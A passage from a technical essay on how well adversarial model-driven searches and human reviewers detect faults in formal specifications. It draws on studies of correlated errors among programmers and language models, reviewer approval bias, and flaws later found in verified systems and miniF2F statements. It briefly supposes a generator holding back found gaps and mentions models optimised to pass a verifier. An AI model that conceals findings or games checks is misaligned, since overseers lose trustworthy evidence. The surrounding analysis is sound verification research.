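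The effect can be much larger than that. In one of their numerical examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, getting below that rate takes 17 versions.

The same reasoning applies to several attackers and one faulty specification. Let θ now be the probability that a randomly chosen attacker misses a particular fault. The probability that *n* attackers all miss the fault is the average of θⁿ over all faults. As *n* grows, this average falls towards *b*, the share of faults with θ = 1.

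Even without a complete blind spot, uneven difficulty weakens the evidence from repeated searches. Suppose an attacker misses each fault with probability θ, where θ = 0.1 for the easy half of faults and θ = 0.9 for the hard half. One attacker misses 50% of the faults, and two attackers both miss 41%, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. The second attacker's failure therefore multiplies the odds that the specification is adequate by about 1.2 instead of 2.

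### Mistakes that independent programmers share

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

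The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led us to expect only about 126 such inputs.

Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its results. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

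Each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson also believed that none came from ambiguity in the specification. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They warned that the result came from one fairly small program and may not extend to others.

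In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems wrote the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, using three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs mishandled conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points. If the points are almost in line, that circle is enormous, but a much smaller one whose diameter joins the two outer points contains all three. This mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. If a specification's author and an adversarial generator both made it, the generator would accept the wrong circle as correct.

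Using several agents still helped. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. A search could gain even more from several attackers, because only one has to notice a gap, while a correct vote needs a majority.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

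Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with only 2.2 for having the same developer. A stronger attacker may therefore be more likely to repeat a strong author's mistakes.

However, this measure ignores how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that does include this. Of the cases in which at least one model is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For a specification search, the most useful figure is the share of the author's mistakes that the attacker repeats, which corresponds to *b*. The invented figures below show how these quantities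 can differ, assuming that the attacker exposes every mistake it does not repeat.

| Out of 100 specifications | Weaker author and attacker | Stronger author and attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Author is wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Both make the same mistake | 10 | 5 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 50% | 83% |
| Share of author's mistakes that the attacker repeats (*b*) | 25% | 50% |
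| Probability of adequacy before the search | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of adequacy after a failed search | 86% | 95% |

The stronger attacker's failure is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4. People can still be more confident in the stronger author's specification, but most of that confidence comes from the author's accuracy.

Evidence from programming complicates the finding that stronger models share more errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 contest problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests much more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models than the weaker models' failures did. This is compatible with the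 earlier finding, because programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs and some of the stronger models in this group were not at the frontier in 2026.

The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance, the average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. This makes searches less reliable, since gaps in specifications often concern edge cases. Misreadings may be more common in everyday work, because the contest problems had precise descriptions and Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems with several valid outputs.

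A value of 0.3 for *b* is plausible when a model attacks its own work. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a method that has a model write several programs for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. Disagreement exposed more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs. In the rest, either the model made the same mistake every time or the test inputs did not reveal the difference, so consistent mistakes accounted for less than a third. These were mistakes in programs, though, not in specifications.

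### Mistakes that come from shared material

An author and an attacker can also make the same mistake because both have read the same faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* gave three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with a correct statement of what the program should do. The models were not told that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make such a program fail verification, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs.

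A small number of specifications let the faulty program pass. Of the 33 that GPT-5.5 wrote, 27 followed the code instead of the requirement and 6 were too weak. For DeepSeek-v4-pro, the figures were 36 and 33. GPT-5.4-mini also followed the code more often than it wrote weak specifications. These labels came from an automatic procedure that agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

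A specification that repeats an error in the code can leave the generator with nothing to exploit. Suppose the requirement is to count the whole numbers from *m* to *n*, including both ends, but the code returns *n* − *m*. If the specification also defines the result as *n* − *m*, it allows only one output for each input, and every program that satisfies it is wrong. A generator that has read the code may accept *n* − *m* as correct, but one that has read only the requirement can count the numbers from 3 to 5, get 3 instead of 2, and notice the error.

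Having a model read the requirement before the code is not enough. When the researchers had each of three models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the code, the total number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Adding rounds of revision, guided by the verifier and an LLM judge, raised it to 799. A search is safer if at least one attacker never sees the code.

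### A model that judges its own specifications

Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed at least one test, and it accepted 49 as correct. If a search missed faults at that rate and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would raise confidence in a specification from 80% to 94% (a likelihood ratio of 3.9).

No other model judged the same specifications in the experiment, so the results cannot separate shared blind spots from the general difficulty of judging specifications. Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex write Python programs for 187 of the problems on which its specification was wrong. It solved 153, which suggests that it usually understood the tasks. In most of those 153 cases, the model probably made its mistake when turning its understanding into formal conditions, and a generator working from the same description has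 a fair chance of noticing such a mistake. Shared misreadings are more likely among the other 34 problems.

Some of their tests come from *hacks*, the inputs that Codeforces competitors devise to break one another's programs. A wrong answer from the targeted program becomes a test that the postcondition should reject, and an input that the site rejects as invalid becomes a test that the precondition should reject.

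When the tests checked only whether specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, 77% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed. Adding tests of invalid inputs and wrong outputs, most of which came from hacks, reduced this to 58%. The pass rate fell from 82% to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 59% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These drops show the value of testing what a specification should reject, but they do not show that people write better tests than models. The original tests contained no wrong outputs, so adding wrong outputs from any source could have lowered the scores. The drops are also partly due to specifications that accept invalid inputs, a fault that a search for degenerate implementations cannot expose.

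### Ways to make the search more independent

One remedy is to use an attacker from another model family. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement possible if their failures had been independent. Mixing models raised this to 44%, while varying the prompts made almost no difference. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found an average error correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. It estimated that 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

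Switching to another company's model may help even less if both models are among the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, 0.40 between judges in Google's Gemini family, and 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The pattern was less clear on a second dataset, and the experiment does not show what causes it. Still, an open-weight model may give a more useful second opinion than another frontier model, even if it is less accurate.

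The attacker can also pick up mistakes from the author's notes. If the notes wrongly say "the list is strictly increasing", an attacker that reads them may adopt the mistake even if it would have read the description correctly. Withholding the notes prevents this and has no downside, but it does not remove mistakes that both models would make anyway.

Experimenters can go further by having the attacker start from the informal description. The attacker chooses difficult inputs and writes down the outputs it expects before it sees the specification. The experimenters then check whether the specification covers these inputs and accepts only those outputs. For the position-finding function, the attacker might list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and expect 1 as the position of 20, which would reveal the faulty precondition. But this check can only be as good as the description. In the Clover experiments,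 GPT-4 missed half of the weakened specifications when the description had the same gap.

Cases written by people are probably more independent of a model's mistakes, though the evidence is indirect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The study puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But people share mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and writing cases by hand takes time. Hacks are also useful because competitors aim them at real programs, so they reflect mistakes that programmers actually make.

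Having several models vote on whether a program is degenerate can lose the benefit of their different blind spots, because the majority can outvote the few models that notice a fault. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a search, a person can instead examine every program that any model flags, which finds more faults but also produces more false alarms.

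The choice of attacker involves a trade-off between strength and independence. Suppose a strong attacker shares 30% of the author's faults and finds 95% of the rest. A weaker attacker shares only 10%, all of which the strong attacker shares too, but it finds just half of the others. If their misses are otherwise independent, failed searches have the following effects:

| Search that fails | Miss rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of adequacy (80% before) |
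|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker once | 55% | 1.8 | 87.9% |
| Strong attacker once | 33.5% | 3.0 | 92.3% |
| Strong attacker twice | 30.2% | 3.3 | 93.0% |
| Strong attacker, then weak attacker | 21.8% | 4.6 | 94.8% |

The strong attacker is the better choice for a single search. After that, a search by the weak attacker adds more than any number of further runs by the strong one, because it can find some of the faults in the strong attacker's blind spot. This advantage would disappear if the weak attacker could not write or prove the necessary programs.

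Experimenters can reduce that problem by having a strong model produce many different verified programs and a model from another family, or a person, examine their outputs using only the informal description. Writing and proving a program requires a strong model, but recognising that its output is wrong depends more on reading the task differently from the specification's author. In the sorted-list example, the strong model would supply the ordinary binary search, and the examiner would only need to try it on a list with repeats.

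The division also gives experimenters a way to estimate *b*. They can use human-written tests to find specifications that a model got wrong without being asked to, then count how many of the faults the search still misses after many runs. Planted faults are less suitable, because the person who planted them may not have misread the task the way a model would.

All these estimates assume that the generator is trying to find gaps in the specification. If it has a reason to hold back, a failed search is uninformative, because the generator may report nothing even when it has found a gap.

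## How human review of specifications compares

A human reviewer rarely has a reason to hold back and may not share the model's blind spots, but people miss faults too. We can weigh a reviewer's approval as we weigh a failed search, by comparing how often the reviewer approves adequate and inadequate specifications. If most specifications are adequate, a reviewer who approves almost everything will usually be right, but their approval is weak evidence. If a reviewer approves 70% of adequate specifications and 60% of inadequate ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and approval raises an 80% chance of adequacy to only 82%.

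### Whether people notice that a specification allows a bad outcome

Temporal logic describes how conditions hold over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic adds numerical values and time limits, so a specification can require a robot to reach a flag within 30 steps. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people could review specifications in this logic. Some participants came from formal-methods research groups, but most were from the general public.

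Each participant saw 30 positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or no plan could satisfy it. A losing plan that satisfies the specification corresponds to a degenerate implementation.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

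Siu and colleagues found that participants were strongly biased towards approving specifications. Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose, an even larger effect (*d* = −1.12). The researchers suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification invalid.

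Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in their answers, but their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong ones, so an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular approval is correct. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right.

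The 45% figure is not a good estimate of the accuracy of professional review, because the task was new to everyone, most participants had just learned the notation, and a mistake cost them only a 67-cent bonus. The bias is more likely to carry over to professionals, because earlier studies had also found it in trained people. Siu and colleagues describe Vinter's work on computer scientists trained in Z, an older specification language, who often reasoned from habits of everyday language instead of logic. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

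People with training also misread simpler formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four surveys of students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which has no numerical time limits. The project began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning that introduced the logic with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Their questions covered three skills: translating a formula into English, translating English into a formula, and deciding whether a given sequence of events satisfies a formula. Many of the questions used a panel with red, green and blue lights. In this logic, "red until green" means that green must eventually come on and red must stay on until then. An English speaker might also expect red to go off when green comes on, but the formula doesn't require that.

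Students and researchers made similar errors, most often when writing formulas. Reading formulas was easier, which is encouraging for review, but a reviewer who can translate a formula correctly still has to work out which unwanted behaviour it allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about sequences of events and again found that participants had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

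### Reading compared with looking for bad cases

If reviewers stop at the first good example, asking them to look for bad ones might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 people and a similar game. A control group read each specification and judged whether it guaranteed a win. Two other groups first had to construct routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes to approve it or one losing route to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked each route against the specification.

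Average accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% in the group that constructed routes without feedback, and 67% in the group with feedback. Guessing would have given 50%. The differences between the groups were not significant, although constructing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

The experiment was too small to show that constructing routes is useless. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, about 15 remained in each group. The results are compatible with feedback causing anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, relative to the control group. This time, participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications, so the size of the approval bias may depend on the task.

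The routes may explain why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of them did not satisfy the specification. When the specification was invalid, the routes given with wrong answers satisfied it more often than those given with right answers. We would expect this if people found three winning routes and took them as proof that every route would win. The rule made this mistake easy because it let people approve a specification on the basis of examples.

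One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. An adversarial generator does the same, and a model can try many more routes than a person. Hurley and colleagues propose that software find such edge cases and show them to reviewers.

### Errors that passed tests and LLM judges

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a reviewer experienced in the specification language. An AI system wrote Lean specifications for 3,037 problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each specification had two versions of the postcondition, one stated in logic and one that Lean could run on test cases. All the specifications had passed their tests and the LLM judges.

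The team then had AI agents try to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree on every valid input. Separately, a team member compared 300 of the specifications with their problem descriptions, without help from any model, and recorded an error only after finding a test case that exposed it.

These checks found 14 specification errors in the 300 problems. The review alone found 9, the proof attempts alone found 2, and both found the other 3.

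The two errors the reviewer missed would be hard for anyone to see. In one, the author meant that for every position *i* below *n*, condition *A* holds exactly when condition *B* does. Lean instead grouped the symbols as "(if *i* is below *n*, then *A*) exactly when *B*". The text looks right, but the resulting postcondition rejects every output. The other error involved decimal arithmetic that Lean's logic does not define precisely enough for a proof.

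All 9 errors that only the reviewer found had passed the proof stage. If both versions of a postcondition contain the same misreading, they agree, and the proof succeeds.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

*Capture-recapture* is a method from ecology for estimating the size of a population from two overlapping samples. Suppose someone catches 12 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 3 of the next 5 fish caught have marks, then about three-fifths of the fish in the pond are probably marked, so the pond holds about 20.

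Here the review found 12 errors and the proof attempts found 5, with 3 in common. The estimated total is

12 × 5 / 3 = 20,

which would leave 6 errors undiscovered. With so few errors, the estimate is very uncertain. If the overlap had been 2 instead of 3, the same formula would have given 30, and an overlap of 4 would have given 15.

The calculation also implies a detection rate of 0.6 for the reviewer, who found 3 of the 5 errors that the proof attempts exposed. If that rate applied to all errors and the reviewer raised no false alarms, a clean review would multiply the odds that the specification is adequate by 2.5. But a sample of 5 errors is compatible with any rate from about 0.15 to 0.95.

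The estimate of 20 assumes that the two methods are independent, so that an error found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If some errors are easier to spot than others, both methods will tend to find the same ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if the methods specialise in different errors, because the overlap is then smaller than independence would produce.

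Proof and review do specialise to some extent. The proof attempts could expose disagreements between the two versions of a postcondition, but not a misreading that both versions contained. Suppose the proof attempts found every error they could expose, 5 in all, and no others. The 9 remaining errors are then misreadings that only review could find, and the total depends on how many misreadings the reviewer missed:

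| Share of misreadings that the reviewer found | Misreadings in total | All specification errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 35 |

The capture-recapture estimate matches the middle row because it assumes that the reviewer is as good at noticing misreadings as at noticing the errors exposed by proof. A careful reader who compares a specification with its description may well be better at noticing misreadings, which would put the total below 20. But the reviewer may also have misread some descriptions in the same way as the model did. Neither method would find those errors, and there could be many of them without any effect on the overlap. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than 20.

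An adversarial generator could be one of the two methods in a study like this. If reviewers and the generator examined the same specifications, the overlap between the faults they found would help estimate how many both had missed. The same problem would arise, though, because reviewers can find kinds of fault that the generator cannot.

### Specifications that accept too many inputs

A second review by Wang and colleagues illustrates such a fault. They trained two models to write specifications and took 50 specifications from each model, all of which had passed the tests and LLM judges. Two reviewers each read 60 of the 100, without knowing which model had written them or what the automatic checks had found. The reviewers agreed on all 20 that both had read.

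Ten of the 100 specifications were wrong. In each, the precondition omitted a constraint that the problem description stated, but the postcondition was correct. Three omitted a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, three omitted limits on values or permitted characters, three a requirement on the structure of the input, and one a time format.

A search for degenerate implementations could not have revealed any of these errors. Let *x*₀ be an input that the description rules out but the precondition admits. The intent accepts any output for *x*₀, because nobody meant the program to handle it, while the specification accepts only outputs that meet the postcondition. The specification and the intent agree on every other input. The set *F* of input-output pairs that the specification accepts therefore lies inside the set *I* that the intent accepts, so every program that satisfies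 the specification is acceptable.

For example, suppose a function should add up a list of numbers, and its description guarantees that the total fits in 32 bits. If the precondition omits this guarantee, a program that uses 32-bit arithmetic is correct on every intended input but fails to verify, because it gives wrong totals for very long lists. The specification is too strong, and the search cannot find this kind of fault, as shown in the earlier table of findable faults.

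*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on 110 Dafny programs in which ordinary test assertions consistently exposed postconditions that were too weak. Adding statements that should fail verification helped in a few cases where a precondition allowed too many inputs or a postcondition was too strong. For example, if Dafny accepts a call with an invalid input, the precondition is missing a constraint.

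A reviewer can find faults that the search cannot, so even a mediocre reviewer may add more than a second search. In the earlier example with invented figures, one failed search raised the probability that the specification is adequate from 80% to 90.2%, and a second raised it to 92.5%. If a reviewer examines the specification after the first search instead and finds nothing, the probability rises to 95.8%, assuming the reviewer finds 60% of the remaining faults of every kind and raises no false alarms. A reviewer who finds only about a quarter of the remaining faults would match the second search.

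### Automated probes and an analysts' audit

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) compares an automated check with human review on the same requirements. The requirements describe the behaviour of old business software in ordinary language, so the comparison is only a rough guide to formal specifications.

Each probe pairs a question about the software's behaviour with a reference answer taken from the code. For example, the question might be what discount an order of exactly 1,000 receives. A language model answers the question from the requirements alone, and a separate model call compares its answer with the reference. The probe fails if the answers conflict or if the requirements do not contain the answer.

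For one industrial system, professional analysts had audited the requirements independently. The table shows how often the two methods pointed to the same requirement.

| | Cited by a failing probe | Not cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the analysts | 33 (77%) | 10 | 43 |
| Not flagged | 374 (45%) | 455 | 829 |

The methods agreed more often than chance would predict, with an odds ratio of 4.0. But the absence of a failing probe was only moderately informative. It raised the probability that the analysts had not flagged a requirement from 95.1% to 97.8%, multiplying the odds by about 2.4.

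We cannot treat the 374 requirements in the lower row as false alarms, because the audit was not exhaustive. Some may contain faults that the analysts overlooked, and the model may be wrong about others. When an expert checked 120 of the automatic verdicts on another system, 93 were correct.

Asking more people did not always settle the matter. Five specialists examined 24 reported problems in that other system. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected 7, and the panel tied on 2. Overall agreement was low, with the specialists mostly agreeing about data and business rules but disagreeing about screens and navigation. Erata and colleagues conclude that people must state what the new system should preserve before anyone can judge whether an omission is a fault. Reviewers of a formal specification need the same information to decide, for example, whether the order of equal records matters.

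The probes also use the code as the standard of correctness, so they cannot expose a mistake copied from it into the requirements. An analyst who knows the company's policy could notice the mistake.

### Opinions about specifications

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch. Of these, 73% considered it at least slightly hard to identify specifications that contradict one another, and 44% considered formal notation at least slightly hard to understand. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, 7 found it hard to understand the cause of a contradiction. These answers show what engineers find difficult, but do not measure how many faults they detect.

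These answers show where engineers would welcome help, but they do not provide a detection rate. Confidence matched accuracy poorly in Siu and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason not to infer a rate from the answers. A safety engineer in the Bosch survey described the same problem with temporal logic: "Often you just think you understood correctly".

Ratings of particular specifications contain more information, but they can miss large differences. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 graduate students who had studied the specification language to rate specifications for 14 C functions. For each function, the students saw specifications from four tools and a reference specification that people had written and checked, without knowing which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each one captured the program's intended behaviour. The last column below shows how many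 of the conditions in the reference specifications each tool's output covered in a separate test, using GPT-5, on the full benchmark of 50 programs.

| Source of the specification | Average rating | Reference conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| Reference | 3.95 | 100% by definition |

The students recognised the weakest specifications, but their ratings of the top three sources did not differ significantly. A tool that omitted about a quarter of the reference conditions scored slightly higher than the reference. This may be partly because the researchers chose functions for which every tool had produced a specification. Those functions were probably easier than average, so the specifications the students saw may have differed less than the last column suggests.

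Reviewers who rate a specification are also giving an overall impression, and they can easily overlook a missing condition when all the stated conditions are true. If reviewers must instead supply an input with either a wrong output that the specification accepts or a correct output that it rejects, others can check the result.

### Asking the user about examples

Lahiri argues that a person will still be necessary however good automatic checks become. A program can be checked against its specification, but there is nothing authoritative to check a newly generated specification against, because the intent exists only in the user's mind.

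The argument is strongest where the description leaves something open, because analysis cannot reveal, for example, whether a particular user wants records with equal keys to stay in their original order. It is weaker where the description settles the point. Wang and colleagues' reviewers were not the users of the programs they examined, but they could show that a specification allowed an input that the description excluded. An adversarial generator can also show such a mismatch by producing a program that meets the specification but clearly contradicts the description.

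A user with the final authority may still be bad at reading formulas. Lahiri describes an evaluation in which automated tests found three wrongly labelled specifications and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies that human labellers had missed. Lahiri takes this as evidence that automatic checks are essential. When a system has to consult the user, Lahiri wants each question to yield as many correct specifications as possible.

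TiCoder, described earlier, asks users whether particular outputs are right. It applies this principle by concentrating on inputs where candidate programs disagree. In its study, 15 developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort with it. The study was small and concerned programs, so it does not show that people would judge formal specifications equally well.

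*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the idea to temporal logic. The user labels example sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each label eliminated half the remaining candidates, 20 labels would pick one formula out of a million. The user never has to read or write a formula. However, the right specification must be among the candidates to begin with, and a single wrong label can eliminate it.

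An adversarial generator can supply the examples. It can show a user that a sorting specification accepts [1, 1, 3] as a sorting of [3, 1, 3], instead of asking whether the specification is complete. Most people will see the problem immediately, even if they would have approved the formula.

After a failed search there is no such output to show, but the user can still review other examples. These could include unusual inputs that the precondition admits, such as an empty list or text with unbalanced brackets, and inputs that it excludes. The user would decide whether the program should handle each one. The user could also check what a verified program returns on difficult inputs, which could reveal a specification whose only allowed output is wrong. The user can do all of this without knowing Lean or Dafny.

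### A direct comparison that remains to be done

No published experiment appears to have counted the faults that human reviewers and an adversarial generator each found in the same formal specifications. Hurley and colleagues compared reading with searching, but people did both. Wang and colleagues compared review with proofs that two postconditions agree, and Erata and colleagues compared probes with an audit of ordinary-language requirements.

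A direct trial would need specifications whose faults the organisers already know. They could collect faulty specifications from models that had not been asked to introduce faults, use human-written tests to identify what was wrong, and mix these specifications with others that had passed careful checking. The faulty ones should include postconditions that are too weak, preconditions that are too narrow or too broad, and conditions that require the wrong output. Neither the reviewers nor the people who set up the generator should know which faults are present.

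The organisers would then assign specifications at random to different kinds of examination:

- a reviewer reads the specification and the description;
- a reviewer can also run the specification on chosen inputs and outputs;
- the adversarial generator searches alone, with a recogniser fixed in advance;
- a reviewer sees outputs from the generator's verified programs;
- a reviewer reads the specification after being told that a search found nothing.

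The last of these would test whether reviewers become less careful after hearing that a search failed. If they already tend to approve specifications, hearing this might lower their detection rate, and the two checks together would then provide less evidence than their separate rates suggest.

A detection should count only if it comes with a concrete case that exposes the known fault. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to find every fault, and a generator could get credit for an alarm about something harmless. The organisers should also record false alarms on adequate specifications, and the time and money each method used.

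The trial would have to be larger than most of the studies described here. If each method examined a separate set of faulty specifications, the organisers would need about 80 per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Giving every method the same specifications, with a different reviewer each time, would usually reduce that number. It would also show how many of the generator's misses a reviewer catches, which each method's average detection rate cannot show.

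## Faults found later in specifications that had been trusted

In both verified software and formal mathematics, experts have approved specifications that they later had to correct. The documented cases give rough figures for how often the experts were mistaken and show how the faults were found.

### Verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

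| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the environment | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the intricate rules the computers use to agree with one another, although the team spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. The proofs seem to have worked well where they applied.

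The IronFleet gap concerns repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server that cannot recognise duplicates might add 1 to a counter twice. IronFleet's code recognised duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a degenerate implementation by hand, changing seven lines to disable the feature, and the altered server still verified. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification lacked the guarantee, but said they had known this and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the kind of consistency promised.

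The team also built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the result still verifies. On three relevant functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts respectively to reproduce the gap. A search of 300 attempts on the third function would have missed the gap about 96% of the time.

The second specification fault was in a test program for Chapar. An assertion repeated the condition that the program had just checked, so it was always true.

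Neither specification fault made a server return a wrong answer. A weak specification causes no symptoms while the program is correct, so somebody has to examine the specification itself to find the gap. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one. Such a match is more likely when a model is optimised to pass the verifier, as in Tan's training runs, so the good record of human-written systems probably understates the risk for AI-written ones.

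*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified code, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post highly critical of the company.

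That alone does not make them specification faults. By April 2026, the count had risen to sixteen across six projects, and *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, lists wrong formal specifications alongside bugs in unverified wrappers, false proofs and unsound axioms. Cryspen's co-founder, Bhargavan, had already responded in February with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), which stresses the need to be precise about what the proofs guarantee and says that the company has begun revising its documentation.

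Of the 16 faults in the distributed systems, 11 were in places the proofs did not cover, as were 9 of the first 13 in the cryptographic libraries. A search for degenerate implementations would not have found these faults even if it had exposed every gap in the specifications.

### Theorem statements that experts had checked

Formal mathematics provides more data on specifications. The formal statement of a theorem corresponds to the specification, and the proof to the verified program. A statement is too weak if it claims less than the mathematicians meant, for example because it includes an extra hypothesis. It is too strong if it claims more, for example because a hypothesis is missing, and is then often false.

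miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each stated in English and in Lean, and researchers have long used it to test AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the two versions of more than half the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems could not be proved as written. Many others were too easy. Some Lean versions included a helpful assumption, omitted part of the question, or covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers.

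These simplifications had inflated the measured ability of AI provers. In one experiment, one model translated the English problems into Lean and another tried to prove the translated statements. The best pair produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems. When Ospanov and colleagues excluded proofs of oversimplified problems, the figure fell to 49.2%.

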